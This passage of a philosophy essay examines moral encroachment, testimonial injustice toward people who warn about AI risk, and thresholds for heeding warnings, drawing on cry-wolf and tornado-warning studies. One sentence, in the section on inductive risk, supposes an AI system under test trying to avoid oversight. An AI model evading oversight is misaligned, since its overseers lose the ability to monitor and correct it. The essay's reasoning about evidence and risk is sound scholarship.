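A second argument needs only one premise, and it applies to moderate versions like Bolinger's. Suppose a safe option is worth 60 whatever happens, counting the effects on other people. A risky option is worth 100 if p is true, 1,000 if q is true and −1,000 if r is true. Exactly one of the three is true, with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%. The risky option has an expected value of 90, so it is the better choice, and it would still be better if p were certain. The evidence is therefore good enough to believe p. But p implies "p or r", and taking "p or r" for granted excludes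 q, the only possibility that balances the danger of r. The expected value of the risky option then falls to about 42, below the safe option's 60. So the evidence is not good enough to believe "p or r", even though it follows from p and is more probable. This counts against these versions, because few people would deny that someone who may believe a claim may also believe what obviously follows from it.

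Hirvelä also finds it strange that a belief could become justified without new evidence. If Laura believes that her partner drank, and they later separate on bad terms, her belief may stop wronging her partner and so become justified. But any view on which the stakes affect justification has this result. In the waiter's case, too, the standard of evidence would fall if the diner with the allergy went home, and people who accept that will not find Laura's case much stranger.

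His most serious objection applies only to the radical version. On that version, if a true belief wrongs someone in a given context, no amount of evidence could justify it there. On the moderate version, enough evidence can always justify a belief, because a person who is certain has no chance of error to weigh. Basu's remark that no percentage would help Agnes suggests that Basu faces this problem. Her later view avoids it by allowing a justified belief to wrong someone.

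Hirvelä proposes instead that evidence permits beliefs but never requires them. Agnes's evidence may permit her belief even though it would be morally wrong to form it, and she can satisfy both morality and the rules of evidence by suspending judgement. This is simpler than saying that moral considerations change how much evidence a belief needs. But it implies that a person who sees her favourite mug in the dishwasher and forms no belief about where it is has broken no rule of evidence. Hirvelä accepts this and says that the person's failure is practical.

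### The Universe Club and the Racist Club

Goodsell and Hawthorne doubt that the belief is what wrongs Franklin. They imagine Sally, a union organiser who visits the Universe Club, where, because of discrimination, nearly everyone from her ethnic group is staff. She sees Jim, who belongs to the same group, takes him for an employee and introduces herself, hoping to persuade the staff to join a union. Jim is in fact a member and an eminent scholar. Sally has the same evidence and makes the same mistake as the woman who gave Franklin her ticket, yet it is far from clear that Sally has wronged Jim.

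The comparison suggests that the woman wronged Franklin mainly by ordering him about, and perhaps by attitudes that Sally doesn't share. Basu's example of Nathaniel suggests otherwise, since she thinks he does wrong even though he gives no orders. But Goodsell and Hawthorne note that Nathaniel treats the staff as items to count. Sally's case is the better test because it isolates the belief better. Bolinger has less trouble with it, because she can say that the good Sally hopes to do for the staff outweighs a small risk of insult.

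The belief in their next case has much better evidence. A club has never admitted anyone who was not white. Today its racist owner has an unforeseeable change of heart and admits Jacob. Jerry, who saw the old policy in force yesterday, assumes that Jacob is staff and tells him to fetch a coat. On any earlier day, Jerry would have known that anyone there who was not white was staff, so he seems justified in believing it of Jacob today. If the woman's belief wronged Franklin, Jerry's surely wrongs Jacob. A belief can therefore be justified and still wrong someone.

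That refutes the claim that the two never go together, unless its defenders give up their judgement about Franklin. It does not refute Basu's later view or the more modest claim that moral stakes sometimes raise the threshold, so Goodsell and Hawthorne need their argument about credences to answer those.

### Whether morality can change a credence

Changing the threshold t does not change a probability. Agnes can be 91% confident that the man is staff and still not believe it outright. Bolinger says this is often the right combination, because someone who is confident without believing outright keeps looking for evidence and allows for the chance of a mistake. She adds that a statistic about race may not justify even that confidence, because race may be the wrong reference class.

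Goodsell and Hawthorne reply that many of the attitudes people resent are not outright beliefs. A woman who grips her handbag when a stranger from a poor minority approaches does not believe that he will rob her, and may think it only slightly more likely than usual. Schroeder's own examples include a manager who suspects that a young married woman wants a job for its maternity benefits. If moral encroachment affects only outright belief, it does not apply to these attitudes. Like Elizabeth Jackson and James Fritz, who defend moral encroachment, Goodsell and Hawthorne conclude that it would have to affect credences to be significant.

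They then argue that it cannot. In one example, Victor is visiting a company where he wants to impress the managers. He knows that it employs 1,000 women and that exactly 10 of them are managers. He hears a woman called Joan talking in the corridor, thinks she is unlikely to be a manager, and relaxes. If nothing sets Joan apart from the other women, his credence that she is a manager should be 1%.

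Suppose he were morally required to raise it to 30%. His credences for all 1,000 women must add up to 10, because he knows how many managers there are, so his average for the other 999 would have to fall to 0.97%. He would be treating Joan more generously than the others merely because he had heard her voice. He can't be that generous to everyone, either. If he gave each woman a 2% chance, he would expect 20 managers while knowing that there are 10, which would break the laws of probability.

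Victor could give up those laws, but Goodsell and Hawthorne argue that the problem would return when he acted. Suppose he can bet on each woman, paying 1 unit for a prize worth slightly less than 100 if she is a manager. If he takes all 1,000 bets, he is certain to lose overall. To avoid that, he must refuse some, and he then treats those women as if their chance of being managers were about 1%.

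Babic and Johnson King would reply that people rarely know such exact totals and usually have only a sample. Goodsell and Hawthorne therefore change the case so that Victor does not know how many of the women are managers. He picks 300 names from the list, apparently at random, and learns that none of them is a manager. The chance of this would be about 1 in 100 million billion if there were 100 managers among the 1,000, and nearly 3% if there were 10. Victor can reasonably go on expecting many managers only if he was almost certain of it beforehand or suspects that his choice of names was not random.

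This would have strange results. If Victor started with Babic and Johnson King's prior of 300 imagined successes and 100 failures, he would still expect 43% of the remaining 700 women to be managers after finding none among the first 300. He would also miss strong evidence that the company discriminates against women, so the generous estimate would be a moral mistake as well as an intellectual one.

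This is a strong argument against moral encroachment on credences, at least where the figures are good and nothing relevant distinguishes one member of the group from another. It is weaker where evidence is scarce, and it doesn't refute Bolinger's version, because Victor can keep his credence at 1% and still not take it for granted that Joan isn't a manager. But her version then applies only to people who treat a question as closed. A listener can think a warning is probably false without violating it, as long as they stay open to further evidence.

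## Whether a discounted doomsayer suffers a credibility prejudice

A listener may think a warning is probably false because past doomsayers were wrong, or simply because the listener dislikes people who talk about the end of the world. The two reasons can look the same to an observer. Miranda Fricker's theory of testimonial injustice is the usual starting point for telling them apart.

### Fricker's account

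Fricker (2007) holds in *Testimonial Injustice* that listeners should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. A credibility deficit is a testimonial injustice when the listener's prejudice causes it, and in her central cases the prejudice is against the speaker's social identity.

Her main example comes from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a black man in Alabama in 1935, stands trial for raping a white girl. His lawyer shows that her attacker led with his left fist and that Robinson's left arm is disabled. The white jurors convict him anyway, because they cannot see a black man as truthful when he contradicts a white girl.

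The stereotypes behind such injustices are widely held, disparaging associations between a social group and some trait. According to Maitra's *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice* (2010), Fricker adds that people keep these stereotypes despite counter-evidence because of an ethically bad emotional investment, such as contempt.

A credibility deficit that doesn't stem from prejudice is only an error. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a man she has met, finds him listed under medical sciences, and gives little weight to his views on a debate in ethics, though he is actually a medical ethicist. She has misjudged him but done him no injustice, even if her search was careless. Likewise, a reader who ignored Coxon after mistaking him for a publicist would be wrong about him but not unjust.

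People face racial prejudice in courts, schools and workplaces, so Fricker calls the injustices it causes systematic. She calls injustices confined to one part of life incidental. Her examples are journal referees with a dogmatic prejudice against a research method, and a conference where scientists dismiss philosophers of science as out of touch. If people who warn about AI face prejudice, it probably resembles these cases more than Robinson's. Fricker thinks incidental injustices can still ruin a person's life if they keep recurring in the work that matters most to them.

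### When a reliable stereotype misleads

Fricker thinks listeners need generalisations about whom to trust, because conversation moves too fast for them to judge every speaker from scratch. Even a reliable generalisation has exceptions, and Maitra recounts three of Fricker's examples: a sincere man who looks shifty because he is shy, an honest used-car salesman, and a habitual liar who truthfully shouts that the house is on fire. Fricker thinks a listener who disbelieves any of them is unlucky but does no wrong.

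A discounted warner is more like the salesman than the liar, because people disbelieve him for the conduct of others rather than for his own lies, as when readers hold Ehrlich's mistakes against Coxon. On Fricker's account, then, trusting warners less does them no injustice when a reliable record supports it, even if one of them turns out to be right.

But the record of failed warnings must be reliable. Begby, in *The Epistemology of Prejudice*, points out that people mostly distrust used-car salesmen because of anecdotes they have never checked. The same is true of doomsayers, whose failures people know from a few famous stories.

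Even an accurate stereotype can lead to mistakes about individuals. Puddifoot's *Stereotypes, Epistemic Dilemmas and Epistemic Dispositions* gives the example of Alexandra Wilson, a black British barrister whom people at court repeatedly mistook for a defendant. People who apply stereotypes tend to overestimate how alike a group's members are, and to explain behaviour by the group's supposed character when the situation explains it better. A reader who correctly believes that most doomsayers are wrong may therefore overestimate how much Coxon resembles Ehrlich, and attribute Coxon's resignation to an anxious temperament rather than to what he saw at work.

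Maitra thinks Fricker's account wrongly implies that some innocent listeners have wronged a speaker. In one example, Zara, who has more news than she can read, deletes an article because its author calls himself a "committed tea-partier", a supporter of an American right-wing movement, though he is in fact a trustworthy source on his subject. Zara's stereotype meets Fricker's conditions, but she does not seem to wrong him, because she never owed him a hearing. Jurors do owe witnesses a hearing, since they have undertaken to weigh what witnesses say.

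Maitra also thinks the account excuses some listeners who do wrong. Suppose a police officer dismisses a rape victim because she seems shifty, without enquiring further. Even if shiftiness is a reliable sign of lying, he seems to wrong her, because so much depends on his response and he could have checked her story.

This is a better guide to what listeners owe the people who warn them than Fricker's theory alone. A commuter who skips an article about extinction wrongs nobody. A manager at an AI company who receives a safety report from an employee is more like the police officer, because it is her job to investigate. She must read the report even though most such reports are false alarms.

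### Whether prejudice has to be irrational

Fricker usually treats prejudice as a failure to respond properly to evidence. Begby disputes this using an example that Fricker took from Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up in an isolated farming community where no woman he knows does abstract thinking, and he concludes that women are much worse at it than men. Fricker regards this as an honest mistake. He then goes to university and studies alongside women who are good at it. If he keeps his belief, Fricker says, it is a prejudice.

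Begby replies that most stereotypes are generalizations that allow exceptions, like "ducks lay eggs", which is true even though male ducks do not. Solomon can believe that women are less able on average and still expect to meet able women at a university, because universities select for ability. He found what his belief led him to expect, so he can keep it without making an obvious mistake. Begby adds in *Prejudiced Belief* that a false belief can be justified, as many abandoned scientific theories probably were for the scientists who held them.

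This explains why Solomon would expect some able women at university, but not why there are so many. Suppose he thinks that 1 woman in 100 and 1 man in 5 have the ability, that equal numbers of men and women apply, and that the university admits every able applicant. He should then expect 20 men for every woman. If half his class are women, that is strong evidence against his belief. Begby accepts that enough evidence would force Solomon to revise his estimate, but notes that Solomon could do so and still think women somewhat less able on average.

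Vinten (2025), in *On Prejudice*, defends Fricker with a distinction from M. Giulia Napolitano. "American barns are red" describes how common a feature is, whereas "sea turtles are long-lived" describes the nature of sea turtles and is true even though many die young. Napolitano argues that prejudices are claims about a group's nature. On this view, Solomon has more evidence to consider, because at university he will also learn how long women were shut out of education, which explains what he saw at home.

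The distinction applies to doomsayers. "Most predictions of doom have failed" is a claim about how common failure is, and examples and a fair count can support it. A list of failures cannot establish that "doomsayers are hysterics", because that claim is about what such people are like and needs evidence about the people themselves. Forecasts of resource collapse, for example, seem to have failed because high prices brought new supplies, whatever the forecasters' state of mind.

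Vinten also objects to the definition in Begby's 2021 book, which counts any negatively charged stereotype about a group as a prejudice. That definition would make a low opinion of neo-Nazi party members a prejudice, which few people would accept. The objection does not apply to the definition in Begby's earlier paper, which requires the stereotype to be false. So whether Begby would call a well-founded distrust of doomsayers a prejudice depends on which definition he uses, but he would not have to call it irrational under either one.

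His argument also gives sceptics a reasonable reply when impressive people warn about AI. They can think that most people who predict catastrophe are wrong and still expect a few of them to be brilliant, so Hinton's concern need not change their minds. But the numbers matter, as they do with Solomon's class. A sceptic who thinks that only an excitable fringe worries about AI should be surprised that the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment.

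Brinkerhoff (2025) argues in *Sexist Beliefs in a Sexist World* that a belief is prejudiced when it rests on a desire or an absorbed stereotype instead of on evidence, so even a true belief can be prejudiced. In one of her examples, a man believes that women are unfit for high office because he wants to fit in with his traditional community. By the same reasoning, an engineer who dismisses a colleague's warning because his team laughs at doomsayers is prejudiced even if the warning is false. This is plausible, but outsiders can rarely tell what a belief is based on, and can more easily observe how a person responds to new evidence.

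### How warners differ from stigmatised groups

People choose to issue warnings, and the warning is part of what a listener has to evaluate, so how often predictions of catastrophe fail is relevant information. Robinson's jurors instead relied on his race, which he did not choose and which had no bearing on whether his testimony was true.

People can still face prejudice over a trait they chose. Fricker's philosophers of science chose their profession, yet she thinks the scientists treated them unjustly. It matters more whether the trait is relevant to the truth of a claim. Predicting an imminent catastrophe is relevant, but being 27 or living near San Francisco is much less so.

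People who warn about AI risk have also never faced exclusion comparable to racial segregation, and many of them hold high positions. Hubinger leads a research group at Anthropic, Hinton is one of the most famous people in the field, and Coxon's posts reached a huge audience.

Some doomsayers may even receive too much credibility. Fricker describes a family doctor whose patients ask him questions that only a specialist could answer well and trust his answers too much. An engineer who knows how to train an AI system may be in a similar position when journalists ask about the fate of humanity. Fricker does not usually count excess credibility as an injustice to the person who receives it, but it can mislead other people.

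These differences make it very unlikely that AI warners as a group suffer systematic injustice in Fricker's sense, but individual warners may still face prejudice.

### What labels such as "doomer" and "cult" can do

Calling someone a "doomer" can turn a judgement about their forecast into a judgement about them, and they may keep the name whatever they say next. Suppose a researcher known as a doomer reports an ordinary fault in her company's payroll software, and her colleagues assume that she is exaggerating again. Her views about extinction are no evidence about the payroll software. If the label also affected her job applications and grant proposals, it would begin to resemble the prejudices that Fricker calls systematic.

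A label can also lead people to discount the evidence against it. A review of Begby's book *Prejudice* describes his idea of "evidential preemption", in which people are warned about evidence before they meet it, so that it has little effect. "Doomsayers always say that this time is different" can work this way, because a warner who then explains why AI is different from famine seems only to confirm the description. The word "cult" similarly weakens agreement among experts as evidence, because members of a cult would be expected to agree.

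People who warn about AI risk can do this too. Someone who says that the industry will always call its critics hysterical gives listeners a reason to ignore any criticism of the warning, even correct criticism.

A few hostile headlines are not enough evidence to tell how often such labels harm people who warn about AI. Many people who use the word "doomer" probably still read what the other side writes, and some warners jokingly call themselves doomers.

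### What moral encroachment would require

If moral considerations can raise the amount of evidence a belief needs, they might also protect people who warn of AI risk from being unfairly discounted. How much they do so depends on the version of moral encroachment.

In Basu's radical version, the moral stakes come from a history of exclusion. She says that if racism had never shaped society, skin colour would matter to a person's status about as much as the length of their index finger. People who warn about AI risk have no comparable history, so her reason for demanding more evidence in Agnes's case does not apply to them. Her view also concerns beliefs about people, such as "Coxon is deluded", rather than beliefs about AI, such as "AI will not kill everyone".

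Someone could extend Basu's view by arguing that ridiculing warners is also an injustice that listeners should be sensitive to. But people also ridicule astrologers, failed stock-pickers and executives who promise too much. If a bad reputation were enough to raise the standard of evidence for discounting a speaker, listeners could hardly learn from anyone's record.

Basu faces a similar objection about beliefs in general, since her view seems to make almost every belief about another person high-stakes. She replies that her view requires only "a certain level of epistemic humility". If so, warners should certainly receive it, but evidentialists would also recommend humility where the evidence is thin. The radical view is therefore either too broad when extended to warners or adds little to evidentialism.

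Bolinger's moderate version of moral encroachment concerns the harm done by wrongly taking something for granted. Hubinger loses little if a columnist assumes that he is a crank. A junior employee may lose a promotion if her manager assumes the same of her, and the harm grows if every manager in the industry does. That harm is a reason to leave open whether she is a crank, but not a reason to believe her forecast. It is separate from the harm to everyone else if she is right.

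Moss's rule fits warners better, because it depends on the kind of evidence a listener uses rather than on the history of the group. In a talk summarised in Simon Fraser University's *Spring 2018 Colloquium Series* (2018), she argued that it can be wrong to infer from statistics that a person of Mexican ancestry is even likely to be undocumented. The rule would let a listener say that Coxon is probably wrong only if the listener keeps in mind that he may be an exception. A sceptic who puts the chance at 1% and is willing to look at new evidence can easily do that, but someone who says that doomsayers are always wrong cannot. The rule also protects people from being dismissed as industry mouthpieces when they say that AI is safe.

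### Four tests

A fair discount is about as large as the record of past warnings supports. Under Laplace's rule, 98 comparable failures support a credence of about 1% in the next warning, so someone who calls the danger impossible is discounting it too much. Someone who cites Ehrlich as a reason to doubt Coxon's account of what his colleagues believe is also going beyond what the record supports.

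The discount should also shrink when evidence about the individual case arrives. Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 1% chance of being real, then accepts that new test results are four times as likely if it is real as if it isn't. He should then raise his estimate to about 4%. If he finds no fault with the results but stays at 1%, something other than the evidence is keeping his estimate there.

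Solomon's case shows how a listener could avoid this test by claiming afterwards that he had expected the results anyway. It is better to ask him in advance what would change his mind. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* answers that its author will trust a group that clearly distinguishes its prediction from earlier ones and shows why the difference makes it credible. This commitment is useful because the author admits being "extremely distrustful" of anything resembling a religious narrative.

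Another test is whether the listener counts the same failures twice. Suppose 98 failures support a credence of 1%, and evidence about AI then raises his credence to 10%. If he objects that doomsayers are nearly always wrong and divides the odds by 99 again, he ends up at about 0.1%, even though his starting odds already accounted for those failures. He could fairly lower the likelihood ratio for a different reason, such as evidence that bad arguments for catastrophe often convince careful readers.

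*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* comes close to this mistake. It argues for trusting AI researchers less because AI has often failed to live up to their promises, and even less because their ideas resemble religious ones. But it also uses religious influence to explain the failed promises. If that influence makes researchers unreliable only by making them promise too much, their record of failed promises already reflects it.

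Finally, a fair listener discounts failed reassurers by the same rule. The listener should compare forecasts from each side that could easily have been wrong, rather than simple success rates. Someone who says every morning that the house will not burn down today will be right for decades, but will give no warning on the day of the fire. A listener who trusts Hinton less because AI did not outdo radiologists within five years should also trust Marcus less because deep learning did not hit a wall in 2022. The listener need not trust the two men equally, since they made different claims and have different records.

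People make honest mistakes with probabilities, so failing one of these tests does not prove prejudice. Refusing to correct the mistake after someone points it out is much stronger evidence of prejudice.

### The tests applied to a dismissal and a defence

The Issues & Insights editorial of September 2026 is a useful test case because it dismisses any concern about AI solely on the record of past predictions. That discount is too large. The failure of Ehrlich's forecasts of famine and Carter's of oil shortage is a reason to be less concerned about AI, but it cannot remove all reason for concern about a different danger.

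The editorial also does badly on individual evidence. The editors treated Coxon's report of his colleagues' beliefs as his own prophecy, and so lost the part of his testimony to which Ehrlich's record is least relevant. Calling the warners a "doomsday cult" adds scorn but no new evidence, and readers who lower their trust once for the failed predictions and again for the label may be counting the same failures twice. The editors' main examples are all people who raised alarms, and to pass on symmetry they would need to be as hard on people who confidently predicted that AI would stall.

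The editorial's errors are enough to call its discounting of Coxon badly calibrated, but not enough to call it a testimonial injustice. A single article does not show whether contempt caused the errors or whether the editors would correct them. Coxon's huge audience also makes it hard to argue that the editorial silenced him.

The advocate who searched for false alarms in early 2025 defended AI warners against the charge of crying wolf. The defence does well on the size of the discount, because the advocate tried to find out the record of past warnings, and on openness to evidence, because the advocate named a condition, with a ten-year deadline, under which the charge would be fair.

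The defence is weaker on double counting. A lack of failed predictions is less impressive when many warners gave no dates, and it would mean even less if they followed the advocate's advice to make fewer and vaguer forecasts. Listeners should not count such a record as further evidence in the warners' favour.

The advocate was also lenient in not counting The Future Society's low compute threshold as a failed prediction. Marcus could ask for the same leniency, since his essay was partly right. Someone who excuses The Future Society but counts the essay against Marcus fails the symmetry test, as the editors do if they remember only the failed alarms.

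## Catastrophic stakes and the threshold for dismissing a warning

A listener can discount a warning fairly, give it a 1% chance of being true, and still make a mistake by ignoring it. Most houses never burn down, but people sensibly buy fire insurance. How improbable a danger must be before someone can ignore it depends on how much harm would come from ignoring a real danger and how much from acting on a false alarm.

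### The threshold for heeding a warning

A false alarm means heeding a warning that is false, and a miss means dismissing one that is true. If a warning has probability p of being true, someone who heeds it has a 1 − p chance of paying for a false alarm, and someone who dismisses it has a p chance of paying for a miss. Heeding it is cheaper on average when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

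which is the same as saying that p is above the threshold

p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for dismissing a warning is a 1% chance that it is true. The threshold is 50% only when the two errors are equally bad, and "probably false" is a good enough reason to dismiss a warning only in that case.

Weather forecasters use the same rule in a slightly different form. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's fable. The villagers pay a cost C when they run to help, whether or not there is a wolf, and suffer a loss L if they ignore a real one. They should therefore respond when p, the probability of a wolf, is above C/L. (A false alarm costs C, and a miss costs L − C, because staying at home saves the cost of running.) If six villagers each lose an hour's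 work worth $10, C is $60, and if they stand to lose three sheep worth $200 each, L is $600, so the threshold is 10%. The boy should cry wolf even when he thinks a wolf is only 10% likely. The villagers stopped listening after two or three false alarms, but up to 90% of his alarms could be false without anyone having made a mistake.

### When heeding the warning may not help

These formulas assume that heeding a true warning always prevents the loss. If it does so only a fraction e of the time, the threshold rises to C/(e × L). The table shows the effect when C is 1 and L is 100.

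| How often heeding prevents the loss | Net cost of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 99 | 1% |
| Half the time | 49 | 2% |
| 1 time in 10 | 9 | 10% |
| 1 time in 50 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 time in 100 | 0 | 100% |

In the last row, heeding the warning breaks even only if the danger is certain. If a response makes the danger worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development probably would, no probability of catastrophe can justify it. A sceptic who shows that a proposed remedy would fail has a stronger case against it than one who cites Ehrlich's failed predictions.

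How probable a catastrophe must be to justify a remedy depends on the remedy's cost and effectiveness. Suppose compulsory safety audits would cost a thousandth of the loss and prevent it one time in five. They would be justified above a probability of 0.5%, so even a sceptic who puts the danger at 1% should support them. If a long pause in development would cost a twentieth of the loss and prevent it half the time, the threshold would be 10%. The sceptic should oppose the pause, but Hubinger's estimate of a little over 10% would just justify it. The figures for the audits and the pause are invented, and the method requires a finite estimate of the loss, because an infinite loss would justify acting on any warning.

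### Believing, acting and investigating

The caretaker who receives a call about gas must decide whether to believe there is no leak, whether to evacuate the building, and whether to check the cellar. Suppose an explosion would cost 10,000 and an evacuation, which would prevent the loss, costs 500. The threshold for evacuating is then a 5% chance of a leak. Checking costs 1, and his meter is never wrong. Past calls suggest a 2% chance of a leak.

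| Response | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Ignore the call | 200 |
| Evacuate at once | 500 |
| Check, and evacuate only if there is a leak | 11 |

If 95% is enough for belief, he may believe there is no leak. He is also right not to evacuate yet. But he should check, and checking would be better than ignoring the call even if the chance of a leak were only 1 in 9,000. Checking has the lowest threshold because it takes little effort and he would evacuate only if he found a reason to.

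The threshold is higher when the investigation is less reliable. If the meter detects 80% of leaks but also sounds 10% of the time when there is none, checking is worthwhile only if the probability of a leak is above about 0.7%, because most alarms would send the tenants outside for nothing. A meter that sounded equally often with and without a leak would be useless. Scott Alexander had the same problem with theories of ancient history, because false arguments convinced him as easily as true ones.

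A low credence in AI warnings is therefore not enough to justify refusing to look into them. Investigation must also be expensive, unreliable or unable to change what the person does. Many newspaper readers meet the last condition because few of their decisions depend on the answer. A government or an AI company is much less likely to meet it, since it can pay for tests and act on the results.

### Whether high stakes make a warning harder to dismiss as false

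The discussion so far has covered only how stakes affect what people should do. Defenders of pragmatic encroachment think stakes also affect what people know or may justifiably believe, as in Basu's example of the two diners and the nuts. On this view, a cook who remembers filling a sandwich with almond butter may know what is in it when she plans to eat it herself, but not when she is about to give it to a guest with a severe peanut allergy.

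The philosophers Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defended a precise version of this view in 2002. They argued that a person knows something only if the chance that she is wrong makes no difference to what she should do. In 2005, Jason Stanley put more emphasis on the stakes.

According to Goodsell and Hawthorne, the main motive for such views is the principle that if people know which of their options would turn out best, they should take it. A customer who has read a bank's opening hours on its website seems to know that the bank will be open tomorrow. Yet she should not bet her livelihood on it, so if the principle holds, she does not know it when she is offered that bet.

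Suppose a regulator is 99% sure that a warning is false, and can adopt a rule that costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 1,000 if the warning is true. If she were certain that the warning was false, she should reject the rule. But a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 10, so she should adopt it. On Fantl and McGrath's view, she therefore doesn't know that the warning is false, and would need to be at least 99.9% sure to know it.

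A columnist with the same evidence and no such decision to make might know it. *What's A(t) Stake?* (Baumann 2024) distinguishes event-stakes, knowledge-stakes and action-stakes. Some such distinction is essential here, because extinction would be equally terrible for the columnist and the regulator, but much more depends on what the regulator does.

The view also has a strange consequence. If the only available rule cost 50, the regulator should reject it when she is 99% confident that the warning is false, just as she would if she were certain. She could therefore know that the warning is false. But if an engineer invented a safety test that did the same job for 1, she would lose that knowledge, even though the danger had not changed.

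A baseless warning is one made without good grounds, and it may still be true. Someone who picks an address at random and reports a gas leak there has made a baseless claim, even if the building happens to have a leak. A listener usually has to examine the reasons given for a warning to know that it is baseless. Other people's failed predictions can make it likely that a warning is false, but they can't show that it is baseless, however low or high the stakes are.

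### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science call a similar problem inductive risk, the risk of error when someone accepts or rejects a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. The classic statement is Rudner's argument about drug safety. Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid this risk by only reporting a probability, because they would still have to accept the hypothesis that the probability has the value they report.

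The philosopher Heather Douglas later argued that such choices arise even earlier, when scientists describe their evidence. One of her examples is research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists disagreed about the tumours on the same liver slides. Counting borderline slides as cancer raises the risk of needless regulation, while counting them as healthy raises the risk that people stay exposed to a poison. Someone testing an AI system faces the same choice when it is unclear whether the system tried to avoid oversight or malfunctioned.

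This argument is harder to answer than the one about the regulator, because there is no probability to report until someone has classified the slides. Scientists can reduce the problem by listing borderline cases separately and giving the result under each classification, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the classification.

### The symmetry objection

Drastic precautions have serious downsides too, so high stakes don't clearly favour the warners. A worldwide halt to AI development could delay new medicines and make people poorer, and governments might need intrusive powers to enforce it. If the harm from ignoring a true warning raises the evidence needed to believe that a warning is false, the harm from a needless halt should also raise the evidence needed to believe that it is true.

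Suppose people must be 99.9% sure the warning is false before believing it false, and 95% sure it is true before believing it true. Anyone who gives it a probability between 0.1% and 95% should then suspend judgement. That includes the sceptic, who gives it 1%, and Hubinger, who gives it a little over 10%. Higher stakes on both sides would widen the range.

The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that high stakes alone entitle people to believe a warning. It doesn't support those who dismiss the warning, since they aren't entitled to believe it is false either. It also leaves open what to do. A government that suspends judgement must still either permit AI development or restrict it, and permitting it is a serious mistake if the warning is true. The threshold formula can settle this question because it compares how bad the two errors would be. If dismissing a true warning is 99 times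 as bad as heeding a false one, Hubinger should heed the warning at a probability of 10%, even though he isn't entitled to believe it.

### Cautious decisions with fixed credences

A simpler view is that stakes should change people's decisions but not their credences. Goodsell and Hawthorne point out that having a justified belief doesn't always make it reasonable to act as if it were certain. They cite the philosopher Stewart Cohen, who holds that a person can know a fact that is a decisive reason to act and still not possess it as a reason. McGrath's *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?* examines a related reply, that high stakes defeat the reason but not the knowledge. On either view, the regulator could know that the warning is false and still adopt the rule.

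"I know this is false, but let us take precautions" sounds odd, which is some evidence for pragmatic encroachment. But the regulator can say "I am 99% sure this is false, but let us take precautions" without sounding odd, and that sentence contains everything she needs for her decision, whichever theory of knowledge is right.

Keeping credences fixed also prevents people from counting the stakes twice. If a listener raises his credence from 1% to 5% because extinction would be terrible, and then multiplies the 5% by the size of the loss, he will be willing to pay five times too much for protection. The consequences of a belief also don't show whether the evidence supports it. Goodsell and Hawthorne imagine an evil psychologist who has rigged a nuclear bomb to explode if someone believes that the psychologist owns an even number of cars. That person has an overwhelming reason to avoid the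 belief, but it could still fit the evidence perfectly.

People with different stakes can also share the same credence. Roulston and Smith argue that a forecaster who says only "warning" or "no warning" makes hidden assumptions about how much errors would harm the audience and how many false alarms it will tolerate. Giving a probability instead leaves those judgements to the people who must act.

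### False alarms and later warnings

The formula should also count the harm a false alarm does if it leads people to ignore the next warning. If this raises the total harm of a false alarm from 1 to 3 while the harm of a miss stays at 99, the threshold rises from 1% to about 3%.

The effect could be much larger for a forecaster who has to decide when to issue warnings. In one of Roulston and Smith's models, the share of people who respond equals the forecaster's threshold, so 30% respond if she warns whenever the chance of a storm is above 30%. When precautions cost almost nothing compared with the loss, her best threshold is about 58%, whereas the ordinary rule would put it near zero. Britain's Met Office used a similar figure, 60%, for early warnings of severe weather. But the response rate in the model is an assumption, and Roulston and Smith say little is known about how people really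 respond.

About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, but the official advice is still to take shelter immediately. This is reasonable because sheltering takes a few minutes and a tornado can kill. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the local share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. But casualty figures don't record whether the victims had ignored a warning.

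Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed 804 households by telephone within weeks of 17 weather events. The odds that a household had taken protective action were about 18% lower for each additional ten percentage points in its county's false-alarm ratio. Yet people hardly seemed to notice the false alarms. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, though the true ratio was above 50% in most areas, and these ratings did not predict whether people took protective action. Only 11% of the households that the researchers tried to reach took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

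*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study that surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, found no such effect. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. On average, people guessed that 39% of warnings were false alarms. Those who guessed higher were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also prepare more. After a false alarm, people mostly reported relief, and 58% said it would make them more likely to follow future warnings.

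The two surveys are hard to reconcile. Lim and colleagues had the larger sample, but the average false-alarm ratio in their respondents' counties was about 87%, so the study provides little evidence about places with accurate warnings. Trainor and colleagues asked about events that people could remember clearly, but they called only landlines, and 31% of their respondents were over 65, more than twice the share in the counties they surveyed. Both studies are compatible with either a modest cry-wolf effect or no effect.

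Experiments let researchers control the false alarms people receive. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) had students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss. In one version, paying cost 75 tokens and the loss was 100, so students should have paid whenever the chance of a loss was above 75%. When it was, students with no forecast paid 22% of the time, compared with 62% for those given only a recommendation and 88% for those shown the probability. In every version, wrong forecasts made students less likely to follow later ones, but the effect was larger for those given only recommendations. Explaining how the recommendations were calculated did little to help.

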